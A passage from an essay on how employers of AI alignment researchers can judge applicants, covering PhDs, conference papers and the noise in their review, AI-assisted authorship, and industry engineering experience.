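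Many fellows are also too young to have finished a PhD, and some will start one later. Someone who finishes a bachelor's degree at 22 and goes straight into an American PhD, which Leike said can take five or six years, will be 27 or 28 at the end. A strong PhD graduate with a relevant thesis may get a job at a lab without needing a fellowship. PhDs could therefore make up a small share of MATS fellows even if employers valued the degree highly.

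### Chris Olah's training without a degree

Chris Olah is the best-known example of a researcher who didn't need a PhD. He has no degree at all, but he led research at OpenAI on interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside neural networks) and helped found Anthropic. He described how he got there in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an August 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours.

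Olah left university to support an acquaintance who faced false explosives charges. He then won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to pursue his own projects for two years. In Toronto he met Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks and treated him like one of his graduate students for six months or a year. Olah began visiting research groups and presenting his results. After one talk at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship, which lasted two years. Google Brain had only about 30 people at the time, and Olah spent much of the internship on his own question of what neural networks were doing.

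Olah's case shows that someone can become an excellent researcher without a doctorate. It is also close to what Gleave recommends, because Olah got the training without the degree, through years of contact with outstanding researchers and a lot of freedom to choose problems. His advice to people choosing between a PhD and an industry lab is to compare the particular groups and ask where they would learn most and do the best research.

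Olah did have credentials of a kind. He thought the Thiel Fellowship's approval mattered more than its money, because the adults in his life became supportive once someone had given him $100,000. He also spent about a week writing to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who offered him a PhD place that he did not take up. An employer who knew about that offer would have had some of the evidence that a doctorate provides before Olah had done any doctoral work.

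Not having a degree did limit Olah's options. He said that almost all American visas require an undergraduate degree, so he had to use a visa for people of extraordinary ability. Even a lab that doesn't care about degrees may therefore find it harder to employ a foreign researcher without one. Universities were more flexible than he had expected, and one even encouraged him to apply for a professorship.

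Olah's success does not show that the degree makes little difference for most people. People discuss his case because he succeeded, and nobody has counted those who tried something similar and failed. He thinks almost everyone who emails him for advice should go to university, because few people work hard for long without outside pressure. The field was also much smaller and easier to enter when he started.

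Less extreme cases are probably more useful to employers. The 80,000 Hours career review describes Daniel Ziegler, who dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought the interview was decisive because OpenAI needed to see that he could do the daily work. Catherine Olsson left a PhD on computational models of human vision and went on to work at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic. Both had been admitted to well-known universities, which fits the idea that admission is informative, but OpenAI did not need either of them to finish.

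### Whether five years is too long

Windows Central's *Ex-Google GenAI founder says "AI is going to be gone ..."* (2025) reported that Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, argued against starting a PhD to join the AI boom because AI moves too fast for the degree to be worthwhile. *Do You Really Need a Cryptography PhD in the AI Era?* (2026) made a similar argument about cryptography. It said that zero-knowledge technology, which lets someone prove a claim without revealing the underlying data, had changed almost beyond recognition since 2022, so a student's topic could be irrelevant or already solved by the time they graduated.

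Someone who finishes a five-year PhD in 2026 began it before ChatGPT existed, so much of what they learned about particular models is probably out of date. They may still be good at research skills such as noticing that an experiment has no proper baseline. An employer hiring for immediate knowledge of frontier models should discount the older parts of a thesis heavily, but it has less reason to discount evidence that the applicant can choose a good question.

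The delay is more serious for people who have not started a PhD. Gleave wrote in 2024 that becoming a research lead looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much better to anyone who expects it in ten, since they would have about five years left to contribute. In early 2026, Kidd's central estimate for AGI was around 2033, with a 20% chance of it arriving by 2028. Someone who applies for a PhD in December 2026 would normally start in September 2027 and finish a five-year degree in 2032, about a year before Kidd's central date.

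One commenter on Gleave's post answered this kind of worry by suggesting that a PhD might make someone's research three times better, so doing it for half as long could still be worthwhile. But on Kidd's central date, the student would have one year after graduating, compared with about six for someone who started work immediately, so the degree would have to make their research about six times better to make up for the lost time. That assumes the student does nothing useful before graduating. A student who works on alignment throughout the PhD loses much less, and can leave early if a good job comes up.

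*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* puts more weight on personal fit than on forecasts, but it says that starting a PhD before checking whether one can go straight into the work is a fairly clear mistake. It adds that academics find it harder to work on the most advanced models, which is a larger drawback if those models are likely to develop directly into AGI. A five-year degree would have little appeal for people who expect AGI within two years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that such people may feel they have no time even to write papers.

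Faster research could also weaken Gleave's argument for mentors, which depends on experiments being slow. If AI agents cut the time needed to test an idea from six months to two weeks, a researcher working alone would get about 130 results in five years instead of ten. They would still need to know which results were worth having, the skill employers expect to become scarcer as AI takes over routine experiments. A doctorate is good evidence of that skill only if the student chose the questions. The degree is the same whether a graduate spent four years carrying out a professor's grant proposal or abandoned two ideas of their own before finding a third that worked.

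## What papers at leading machine learning conferences show

An employer who wonders whether a graduate chose good questions can learn more from the graduate's papers than from the doctorate, because the degree represents several years of work and each paper is a single piece of it that anyone can read. However, the person sorting applications may look only at a paper's title, list of authors and conference.

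### What an employer can infer from one paper

Suppose an applicant to an alignment team has one publication, a first-author ICML paper on shrinking image models so that they run on a phone. In machine learning, the first author usually did most of the work, so the employer can infer that the applicant finished a project, wrote it up clearly enough for strangers to follow, and satisfied several reviewers who were not supposed to know who wrote it. Alignment researchers need these abilities too, and it doesn't matter much that the applicant showed them on image models.

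A paper does not show who had the idea. An adviser may have supplied the question and the method and left the student to make them work. The author list doesn't prove who did the work either, because co-authors decide the order and nobody outside the group checks it. Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, so the result may not replicate.

An accepted paper may also address a question that doesn't matter. In explaining its submission policies for 2027, ICLR wrote that reviewers judge both whether a paper's evidence supports its claims and whether its finding is important. It called the first judgement mostly objective, though often laborious, and the second entirely subjective, a matter of the research community's collective taste. An alignment employer who treats acceptance as a sign that an applicant picks important questions is therefore relying on a different community's taste.

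### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees review each one. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported a repeat in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. This time the committees did not know they were in an experiment.

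| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both had accepted papers at random, at the same rate | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on most papers because both rejected most papers. They agreed on only about half of the accepted papers, which are the ones that appear on CVs, so a second committee would have replaced about half of the conference programme. The 2014 estimate is rough because each committee accepted only about 40 of the papers in the experiment. Cortes and Lawrence put the true figure between 38% and 62%. In 2021, some authors replied carefully only to the reviewers who had given them higher scores, which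 may have slightly affected the results.

Acceptance is still informative. In 2021, a paper accepted by one committee had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. An employer who knows nothing else about two papers should prefer the accepted one, but should not treat the rejected one as a failure.

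A spotlight, a distinction that NeurIPS gave to about 3% of submissions in 2021, adds less to an acceptance than applicants might hope. Committees recommended spotlights 48 times among the duplicated papers, and in 26 of those cases (54%) the other committee rejected the paper. That rejection rate is no lower than the rate for accepted papers in general. Both committees accepted all six papers that one of them had recommended for a full talk, but six is too few to conclude much.

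Reviewing is probably noisy at conferences other than NeurIPS, too. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR's public review data from 2017 to 2025 to simulate pairs of committees. At matched settings, the paired committees disagreed at about the same rate NeurIPS measured in 2021.

Careless reviewing explains only part of it. Cortes and Lawrence used a model in which:

Reviewer's score = quality that reviewers agree on + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

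Once the effect of reviewers' leniency was removed, the quality reviewers agreed on and their personal opinions each accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Co-authors also disagree about their own work. When NeurIPS asked them in 2021 to rank papers they had written together, they disagreed about which was better around a third of the time. A recruiter is therefore unlikely to be able to tell which of two papers is better from the names of the conferences that accepted them.

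### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether reviewers had recognised the papers that became influential. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they counted citations to its 414 accepted papers and found essentially no correlation with the reviewers' quality scores (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also traced 680 of the rejected papers and found a weak correlation (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

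They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Part of the contrast may be statistical, since accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a correlation tends to weaken over a narrow range of scores. Citations are also a crude measure of influence. Even so, the result suggests that an employer should treat a conference paper mainly as evidence that the applicant's work is competent, and as poor evidence that it is important. An applicant who has only a rejected paper may have done something more valuable, and an employer would have to read the paper to find out.

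Cortes and Lawrence advised the field to be very wary of judging individual researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences. They were most worried about people early in their careers, who have had little time for good and bad luck to even out. Many applicants for alignment jobs are at this stage, including most recent PhD graduates.

### Luck and persistence in a count of papers

NeurIPS accepted 25.6% of submissions in 2021. If every submission had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, regardless of merit, a paper submitted up to three times would have a 58% chance of getting in (1 − 0.75³). Three attempts can fit within about a year because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have deadlines at different times of year.

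The number of conference papers on a CV depends partly on how the researcher responds to rejection. If each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance, a researcher who submits four papers once each, then puts the rejected ones online and starts something new, can expect one acceptance. Another researcher with four papers of the same quality, who submits each one up to three times, can expect 2.3, which makes his CV look more than twice as good.

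The example exaggerates the effect, because a rejected paper is weaker on average than a new one. If the chance of acceptance fell to 15% after the first rejection, as the 2021 experiment suggests, and stayed there, a paper would have a 46% chance of being accepted within three attempts. However, authors can improve a paper between attempts. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the 1,264 papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014, about a third, later appeared at other venues.

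Persistence is useful in a researcher, so employers can reasonably reward it. But someone who spends months polishing an old result for a third set of reviewers isn't testing anything new during that time. A researcher at a company may also have no reason to resubmit a paper, since the company already has what it wanted from the work.

### Whether more papers mean a better iterator

In MATS's 2024 report, Yams and colleagues gave more weight to the number of papers. They argued that, of two postdocs with equal time in academia, the one with substantially more papers or code contributions is the better iterator, "controlling for quality". Similarly, they argued that the better iterator on a timed programming test is the one who gets the same score sooner. Their claim is about speed, and it applies only when the postdocs have spent equal time in academia and their work is of equal quality.

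Researchers who have spent the same time in academia may have had very different resources. One postdoc may have had plenty of computing power and four collaborators, while another taught two courses a year and worked alone. Author lists make publication counts even harder to compare, because a middle author of twelve papers may have done less than the first author of three. ICLR's organisers wrote that they found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 submissions in one year, yet a few authors have more than that. A fair comparison would use first-author papers from groups of similar size and resources.

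The gap also has to be substantial, because chance alone can produce quite a large one. Suppose two equally good researchers each submit ten papers once, and each paper has a 25% chance of acceptance. They will average 2.5 acceptances each, but about 43% of the time their totals will differ by two or more. If an employer compared a CV with four conference papers to one with two, the difference would often be due to luck.

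Equal quality is the hardest condition to check when comparing candidates by number of papers. The NeurIPS experiments show that two papers at the same conference may be far from equally good, so a hiring manager has to read both candidates' papers to judge whether they are equal. After reading them that closely, the manager already knows most of what the count was supposed to indicate. Code contributions are no easier to compare, because one programmer may split a day's work into twenty commits while another makes a single commit, and coding agents can now produce as many commits as anyone wants.

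A publication list includes only work that someone finished and wrote up. Yams and colleagues reported that safety teams at frontier labs wanted iterators experienced enough to design and run a series of experiments without formalising the intermediate results. Writing a paper largely means formalising results, so someone who quickly tests and drops ideas without writing them up may have few publications and still be the kind of person these teams want.

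If two people worked under the same adviser for the same three years, and a reader judges their first-author papers equally good, six papers against two is strong evidence about who works faster. The count is much weaker evidence when applicants come from different fields and different kinds of employer. Yams and colleagues found that nearly all iterators had proved themselves in another field before they came to AI safety, often as very productive engineers. This suggests that papers unrelated to safety can count for something, but that they are not the only way to show speed.

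### What AI does to the signal

Employers can learn something about a candidate from a paper partly because papers used to be hard to produce. If a machine learning paper takes a capable person most of a year, people who lack the ability or patience won't have written one. AI tools have sharply reduced the work involved. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* announced in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that individual papers are worth less than they used to be, because AI can carry out many research methods without help.

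ICLR received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies* by STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Not all of this growth is due to AI. ICLR points out that much of the field's growth began before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research, but it also describes people who use AI to generate "paper-shaped objects" whose claims they can neither understand nor check.

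In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tested how well some authors knew their own work. He chose ten submissions that were heading for rejection without full review and invited their authors to talk. TMLR reported that most could not answer basic or technical questions. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), Shah met authors from seven papers. Those from three papers could not answer basic questions, and those from another three understood the general idea but struggled with technical details. Only one paper's authors answered everything, and that paper turned out to contain a serious error.

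These ten papers were not a random sample, and TMLR rejected all of them, so they are weak evidence about the accepted papers on a CV. The same is true of the ICLR 2027 submissions collected by Shah (2026). *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* lists 20 that left blanks where results should be or stated in their own text that the numbers were placeholders. That is a tiny share of 60,000, though Shah had not searched exhaustively, and he cautioned that such statements do not prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

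Reviewers catch much of the worst material, but they judge only the paper. If AI produces a sound and interesting paper for someone who barely understands it, reviewers should accept it, even though the publication is little evidence of that person's ability. Employers could once assume that a good paper's first author understood it, but for recent papers they need to check.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, including Shah, 2026) presents a system for testing how well an author knows a paper. It writes an exam based on the paper and the author's account of what they contributed. Each of 31 researchers answered eight questions on one of their own papers and eight on an unfamiliar one, with 15 minutes for each set. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper was higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time. According to 机器之心, one participant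 had asked an AI system to explain the unfamiliar paper from start to finish beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

Payan and colleagues propose using such tests in academic hiring as well as publishing, but the test is not yet reliable enough for either. 机器之心 reports an error rate of about 20% at best, and some participants could not answer questions about parts that their co-authors had done. The test also can't show who had the idea or whether the data are real. Participants did think that searching questions about minor details revealed more than questions about why the research mattered. An interviewer could therefore ask a candidate who wrote the image-model paper why they compressed one layer less than the others, which is harder to rehearse than an explanation of why phones need smaller models.

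Allowing reviewers to use AI made almost no difference to which papers ICML 2026 accepted, according to a randomised experiment reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026). Some reviewers could use language models for limited help, and others could not use them at all. However, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a later survey admitted to using a language model anyway, so the two groups differed less than the rules intended.

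### New rules for authors and proposals for hiring

Theoretical computer science has gone furthest in changing its rules. The organizers of its Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) worry that AI lets people solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and makes every submission public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. Despite the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

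Each STOC submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors can use AI to prepare their slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers may also, under the instructions, reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The video is a modest test because one author can rehearse the talk and give it for the whole group.

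A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change to hiring. In a statement quoted in Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), they ask university committees to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They also want committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand these works, for instance by having them explain the ideas at a blackboard. The July 2026 cut-off treats older papers as better evidence of what a person can do without much help from AI.

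Fortnow, a complexity theorist who has chaired a computer science department, thinks these guidelines are a reasonable choice for committees. He doubts that statements about AI use will help much, because people will word them carefully once their careers depend on them. He adds that counting papers was a problem long before AI and encouraged researchers to divide their work into the smallest publishable pieces. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, argues that Europe already has the solution. Every hiring committee she has sat on asked applicants for three papers and judged those, although only one or two of the jobs she applied for did the same.

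STOC's rules and the faculty proposal concern theory, so an alignment employer cannot simply copy them. Theory papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what, whereas a machine learning paper at least names a first author. A theorist can also defend a proof at the blackboard, where the audience can check each step. Most alignment research is experimental, and someone can explain an experiment well without having run it properly, so an employer would also have to look at the code and data. But limiting the number of papers seems just as sensible in machine learning, and it would give a hiring manager time to read them.

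Machine learning venues have also begun to limit submissions. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most 20 papers, and only one of them may have no author who has previously published at a major machine learning venue. ICLR had found that about a fifth of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also reviewing for the conference. It rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though many were excellent.

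The one-paper limit matters to employers because it restricts outsiders. In 2027, a self-taught researcher without established co-authors can submit only one paper to ICLR, while a student in a well-known group can submit up to 20. ICLR also admits that the rule gives established researchers a reason to put their names on work they did not do. From 2027, how many ICLR papers an applicant has will therefore partly reflect whom they know, and a famous co-author will be slightly weaker evidence that someone famous supervised the work.

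TMLR is trying to learn more about its authors. From January 2027 it will use Payan and colleagues' system to interview some authors before their submissions go to full review, and it will expect much more ambitious projects than it did a year or two ago. It will also ask every author to explain in a sentence or two how the paper fits their broader research plans, and will publish the answers. An employer could compare someone's statements over several years to see whether they pursued a question or just collected papers. A single statement will be weak evidence, since it is as easy to generate as the rest of the paper.

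### Public work that is not a paper

Some alignment employers accept other public work in place of papers, as the AI Security Institute did in its 2026 Model Transparency posting. Leaders of safety organisations seem to agree. Barnes reported that respondents to 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey of 38 such leaders strongly emphasised publishing work in almost any form, including blog posts, comments, videos, software projects and useful tools built with AI. Employers want applicants who can do the job and are proactive, energetic and reasonable, and public work helps them judge this.

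A blog post can show an employer things that a conference paper leaves out. An author can describe a failed experiment, explain why they dropped an idea, or set out a theory of impact that reviewers would have told them to cut. If readers object in the comments, an employer can see whether the author answers the criticism or gets defensive. An author can also publish a post within a week of the experiment, while a conference decision takes months and may depend on which committee reads the paper.

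The survey does not show that a blog can replace papers for a research scientist, because the 38 leaders hire for policy and operations as well as research, and Barnes does not separate their answers by type of job. Several respondents thought a short course or fellowship could teach talented people enough about AI to be hired, except for technical research roles. Blog posts are published without review, so an employer has to judge their quality without help, and AI can write a plausible post even more easily than a plausible paper.

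Working code is harder to fake, because an employer can run it. If a researcher with an ICML paper on image models reproduced a published result on lie detection, posted the code and explained where the numbers differed from the original, a hiring manager could learn more in an hour about the researcher's fitness for alignment work than from the ICML paper. Many of the strongest engineers at AI companies cannot do this with their main work, because their employers forbid them to publish it.

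## What a capabilities or software engineering job shows

Engineers who cannot publish their work may still have done things that few conference authors attempt, such as writing code that hundreds of people at a large company depend on for years. The code behind a paper only has to run for a few co-authors until they have their results, and often nobody uses it again.

An engineer who speeds up the program that feeds training data to a language model has to find out which other teams use the program, persuade reviewers that her version is safe, avoid breaking anyone's experiments, and leave code that others can fix after she leaves. A student who writes the same program for a thesis can skip most of this work.

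Large experiments also require skills that small ones don't. A training run that uses thousands of chips for weeks is expensive to repeat, so engineers have to save its progress, spot trouble early and trace faults that never appear on a single machine. Some alignment research depends on these skills. In a comment on the 2024 report by yams and colleagues, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that the team's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been impossible without research engineers who tackled very hard engineering problems.

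Industry engineers often have to improve one thing without making another worse, such as speeding up a search engine without degrading its results. This gives them practice at much the same trade-off that people face when they build safety measures into a lab's models. A researcher, by contrast, can often publish an improvement on one measure and leave the side effects for later work.

An ordinary software job can show all of this except the machine learning. A capabilities job may also show that someone can run a long series of experiments and quickly decide what to try next, which is most of an iterator's work. Yams and colleagues describe experienced iterators as people who predict in detail how an experiment will turn out and know how they will use their computing power as soon as it is available. Like a doctorate, a capabilities job is evidence of research taste only if the employer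 can find out who chose the research questions.

### What an outside employer can see

Most of this evidence stays inside the company. An outside employer usually sees a job title, some dates and the names of a few referees. Two applicants might both have been members of technical staff at the same lab from 2023 to 2026, one designing the system that restarts failed training runs and the other maintaining an internal dashboard. Their CVs could still look much the same, and the applicants might not be free to give details in an interview.

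The lab's name is some evidence of ability, because its interviewers chose this person from many applicants, much as an admissions committee chooses a PhD student. A promotion is better evidence, because people who saw the work decided on it. Former colleagues can tell an employer more, and employers told MATS in late 2025 that they rely heavily on colleagues they trust. But a referee may have signed the same confidentiality agreement as the applicant, and be able to say only that the applicant was unusually good at finding bugs, without describing any of them.

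Applicants can build something public in their spare time, but hardly any have access to thousands of chips outside a job. Contributing to open-source software with many users is closer to the job, because an employer can read the applicant's code and arguments with reviewers. METR's *Research Stream Lead* posting, as of December 2025, lists widely used open-source projects as one example of outstanding achievement, alongside founding a successful startup.

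A lab can judge its own engineers much more easily than outside applicants because it can read their code and ask their managers what went wrong on the last project. This probably gives internal candidates an advantage over equally good outsiders.

### What lab safety teams want

The best-known account of hiring demand at the labs comes from 31 anonymous interviews that yams and colleagues held in 2024, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, social scientists and policy experts, but it is unclear how many worked on lab safety teams. MATS combined their views into a consensus and did not report how many people held each view.

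Those who worked at labs were most excited about hiring experienced iterators with a strong machine learning background. Their teams had a large backlog of experiments to run and questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also set a very high bar for software skill in virtually every role. Yams and colleagues warned that many developers would "risk drowning" in a codebase the size of Anthropic's, DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Good code keeps saving time after its author has finished, because almost everything a lab does runs on software its own staff wrote.

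A capabilities researcher from another lab fits this description well. A software engineer with no machine learning experience fits only half of it, and yams and colleagues thought iterators hired from outside the field could need six months or more of extra training. They added that universities, labs and bootcamps teach many people roughly the right skills, but don't always produce the mix of research ability and coding speed that safety teams need.

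Job advertisements show similar demand for people who can do both. Weronika (2026) analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board tags each posting with its main skills. The last column below, calculated from her counts, gives the share of research postings that also had a software engineering tag.

| Employer | Postings tagged research | Also tagged software engineering | Share |
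|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 239 | 111 | 46% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 117 | 45 | 38% |
| Nonprofits | 205 | 43 | 21% |
| Universities | 196 | 23 | 12% |

The gap between labs and nonprofits is probably smaller for alignment research alone. The research tag also covers policy research, which nonprofits do a lot of, and many safety researchers write code in jobs that aren't tagged as engineering.

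Outsiders are less likely to get jobs putting safety measures into production, since labs mostly give these to their own engineers. MATS Research found in late 2025 that the work requires senior software engineering skills, which people typically develop over years in industry, and that nobody can study it outside a frontier lab. An excellent engineer from a bank may therefore have the right experience and still lose to an internal candidate.

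Labs consider outsiders for safety research roles if they have particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or are strongly committed to the mission. An engineer could also join a lab in an ordinary job and try to move to its safety team later, but MATS does not report how often this works.

### Smaller organisations

Technical organisations with fewer than ten staff told yams and colleagues that they wanted iterators more than machine learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 staff said they most wanted amplifiers, people who mainly manage researchers and projects.

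An industry job can help a lot with the second kind of employer, because many engineers manage people and few PhD students do. Yams and colleagues considered management experience a strong sign of an amplifier, and found that organisations often successfully hired amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Several growing organisations valued the ability to cooperate and compromise over research vision, which their existing leaders could supply. A nonprofit with 20 staff may care more about an applicant's five years leading an engineering team than about any code they wrote.

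BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed, all at organisations with fewer than 50 staff that could not match the salaries of large technology companies. It combined their answers into illustrative profiles of good candidates. The engineer in these profiles has shipped high-quality code somewhere demanding, such as a large technology company or a fast-moving startup, and can make sound design decisions about complex systems. An engineer who doesn't manage anyone should be able to turn a vague request into a working system in an unfamiliar area. One who leads a team should also have built up a team before.

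According to BlueDot, these managers would accept a few impressive projects as a track record in place of years of professional work. Since few people have spent five years in AI safety, they also accepted excellent work on similar projects elsewhere, provided the applicant had thought seriously about AI risk. Respondents to the survey that Conor Barnes reported in 2025 also recommended startups for gaining engineering experience and learning to move fast.

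BlueDot's profiles suggest that small employers care less about the prestige of a previous job than about how much the applicant did alone. Someone who was one of four engineers at a startup can often point to a whole product and say which parts they built. A capabilities researcher at a lab may have done harder work but relied on a hundred colleagues for data, computing power and tools that a small nonprofit lacks.

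### Evaluators

Experience in capabilities work is particularly useful to organizations that test whether AI systems can do AI research and engineering, an ability that might let capabilities grow faster than people could respond. METR was developing such tests in 2024, and wrote that "the main bottleneck" to progress was having staff with substantial experience of machine learning research and development. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know which parts of the work are hard, or be able to tell whether an AI agent's surprising result is an advance or a bug.

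METR still struggles to hire, but it now describes the shortage more broadly. Its founder, Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI, told Business Insider in 2026 that talent limited METR more than money did, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff, and she wanted to make it many times larger.

The experience METR asks for now depends on the job. As of August 2026, its posting for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job running tests on new models, required strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail. METR called research understanding and taste "nice to have" and did not ask for experience developing machine learning systems. A good infrastructure engineer from outside AI could meet those requirements.

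METR wanted more machine learning experience in a research team lead. As of December 2025, its ideal candidate had led researchers working on frontier systems, for example in alignment or post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable product). Much post-training is capabilities work. METR would also consider engineering managers, and research managers from technical fields such as quantitative trading if they had kept up with the relevant literature.

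In late 2025, METR advertised another research job, *(Senior) RE/RS*, and welcomed researchers, engineers and startup founders. The minimum coding requirement was only that applicants could quickly write a short Python program to answer an important question from data. So some, but not all, METR jobs require deep experience of building AI systems.

Demand for evaluators may soon grow. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people have the skills to staff the independent auditors that a proposed Massachusetts law would rely on. Auditors that recruit from AI companies would gain staff who know how those companies work, but would also have to deal with the shares those staff hold in them.

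### Whether coding agents reduce the value of experience

An applicant's years of writing code might matter less if AI agents can write most of it. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that these tools would lower the minimum technical skill people need to contribute to safety research. He thought young applicants had a good chance of being especially skilled with them because they had used them constantly, while some older engineers had not. A physicist who in 2023 could not have built a system for running experiments may now be able to direct an agent to build one.

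The late-2025 interviews with MATS Research support the opposite conclusion for senior engineers. Interviewees found that experienced engineers got far more out of coding agents than junior ones did, because they noticed when an agent had designed something badly and told it how to improve. Junior engineers often accepted the agents' code uncritically, and someone later had to rewrite it.

Suppose a safety team asks an AI agent for a program that runs 500 tests on every new model. The program works, so a junior engineer approves it. A senior engineer notices that each test contains its own copy of the scoring rule. If the team later corrects the rule but misses some copies, it can no longer compare one month's results with the next.

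Kidd and MATS's interviewees could both be right, because an engineering job teaches people to write code and to judge it. Agents make the ability to write code less valuable, but they also produce much more code for people to judge. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, so an applicant who spent two years at a lab implementing other people's designs has more reason to worry than one who made the designs.

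Agents have improved since those interviews, so the senior engineers' advantage may already have shrunk. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest measurements of models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none useful.

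One explanation is that developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can check. A program's tests run in seconds, but nobody knows until much later whether other engineers will find the code easy to change. Judgement about software design may therefore hold its value longer than coding speed. However, the failed evaluations are more direct evidence about research judgement, which an excellent engineer may have little of.

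In a comment on its late-2025 findings, MATS wrote that labs still wanted iterators but were now looking for ones with extreme research taste. Recent experience may matter too, since some lab teams told MATS that their processes had "completely changed" in three years. A capabilities researcher who left a lab in 2022 may have learned methods that its staff no longer use.

### Whether a capabilities job counts against an applicant

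No alignment employer appears to have said publicly that it counts capabilities work against applicants. The closest statement is a warning from the career advisers 80,000 Hours, who wrote in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* in 2024 that governments, independent evaluators and other employers that particularly value independence "might be concerned about your history", especially if the applicant still had a financial stake in the company. The article did not name an employer that had rejected anyone for this reason.

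The evaluators' published rules are about conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the company to keeping anyone with a financial interest in an organisation out of its evaluation of that organisation. METR tries to mitigate conflicts and discloses any that remain in its reports. A former OpenAI engineer who still owns OpenAI shares could therefore work at Apollo but not on its evaluations of OpenAI. This restriction could be a drawback for a small evaluator that tests only a few companies' models, though the engineer might be able to remove it by selling the shares.

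Some employers, including METR and the AI Security Institute, have openly welcomed people from frontier labs in their job postings. In an older posting, METR also counted familiarity with labs' infrastructure as a bonus, including the technical and security limits on running large models. People are most likely to learn this by working at a lab.

Individual hiring managers may still have private reservations. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. They disagreed sharply about whether such work is acceptable, and several worried that working at a lab leads people to take the risks less seriously. None said that employers turn down applicants who have done capabilities work. One respondent was most excited by alignment researchers who had spent time both inside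 and outside the labs.

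## Whether a strong ML record shows judgement about safety

When people who hire alignment researchers say that a strong machine learning record can mislead them, they mostly mean that it doesn't show whether the applicant can tell useful safety work from useless work. An engineer who has spent five years making language models cheaper to run has plenty of practice at getting hard things to work, but she may never have had to ask whether her work would make anyone safer.

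Gleave and colleagues recommend a PhD to future research leads, but they have the same worry about doctorates. They think a PhD trains students very well to predict how a project will turn out and to get ideas to work, but does very little to help them judge whether the result matters for safety. Students can practise evaluating a theory of impact if other people in their programme care about alignment, but most programmes don't have such people. Gleave suggests that students in those programmes go to safety workshops, work from an office used by safety researchers or intern on a safety team.

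He also advises students to show their ideas to safety researchers, who can comment on how the project would reduce risk, and to other AI researchers, who can judge whether it is feasible and technically interesting. Reviewers at leading ML conferences are mostly in the second group, so an applicant could have six papers accepted without anyone asking how the work would make AI safer.

### Understanding, judgement and motivation

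A record of ML work outside safety does not show whether an applicant understands the arguments that AI could be dangerous, can judge whether a particular project would reduce the danger, or wants to reduce it. A researcher can be strong in one of these and weak in another, though people often treat them as one quality.

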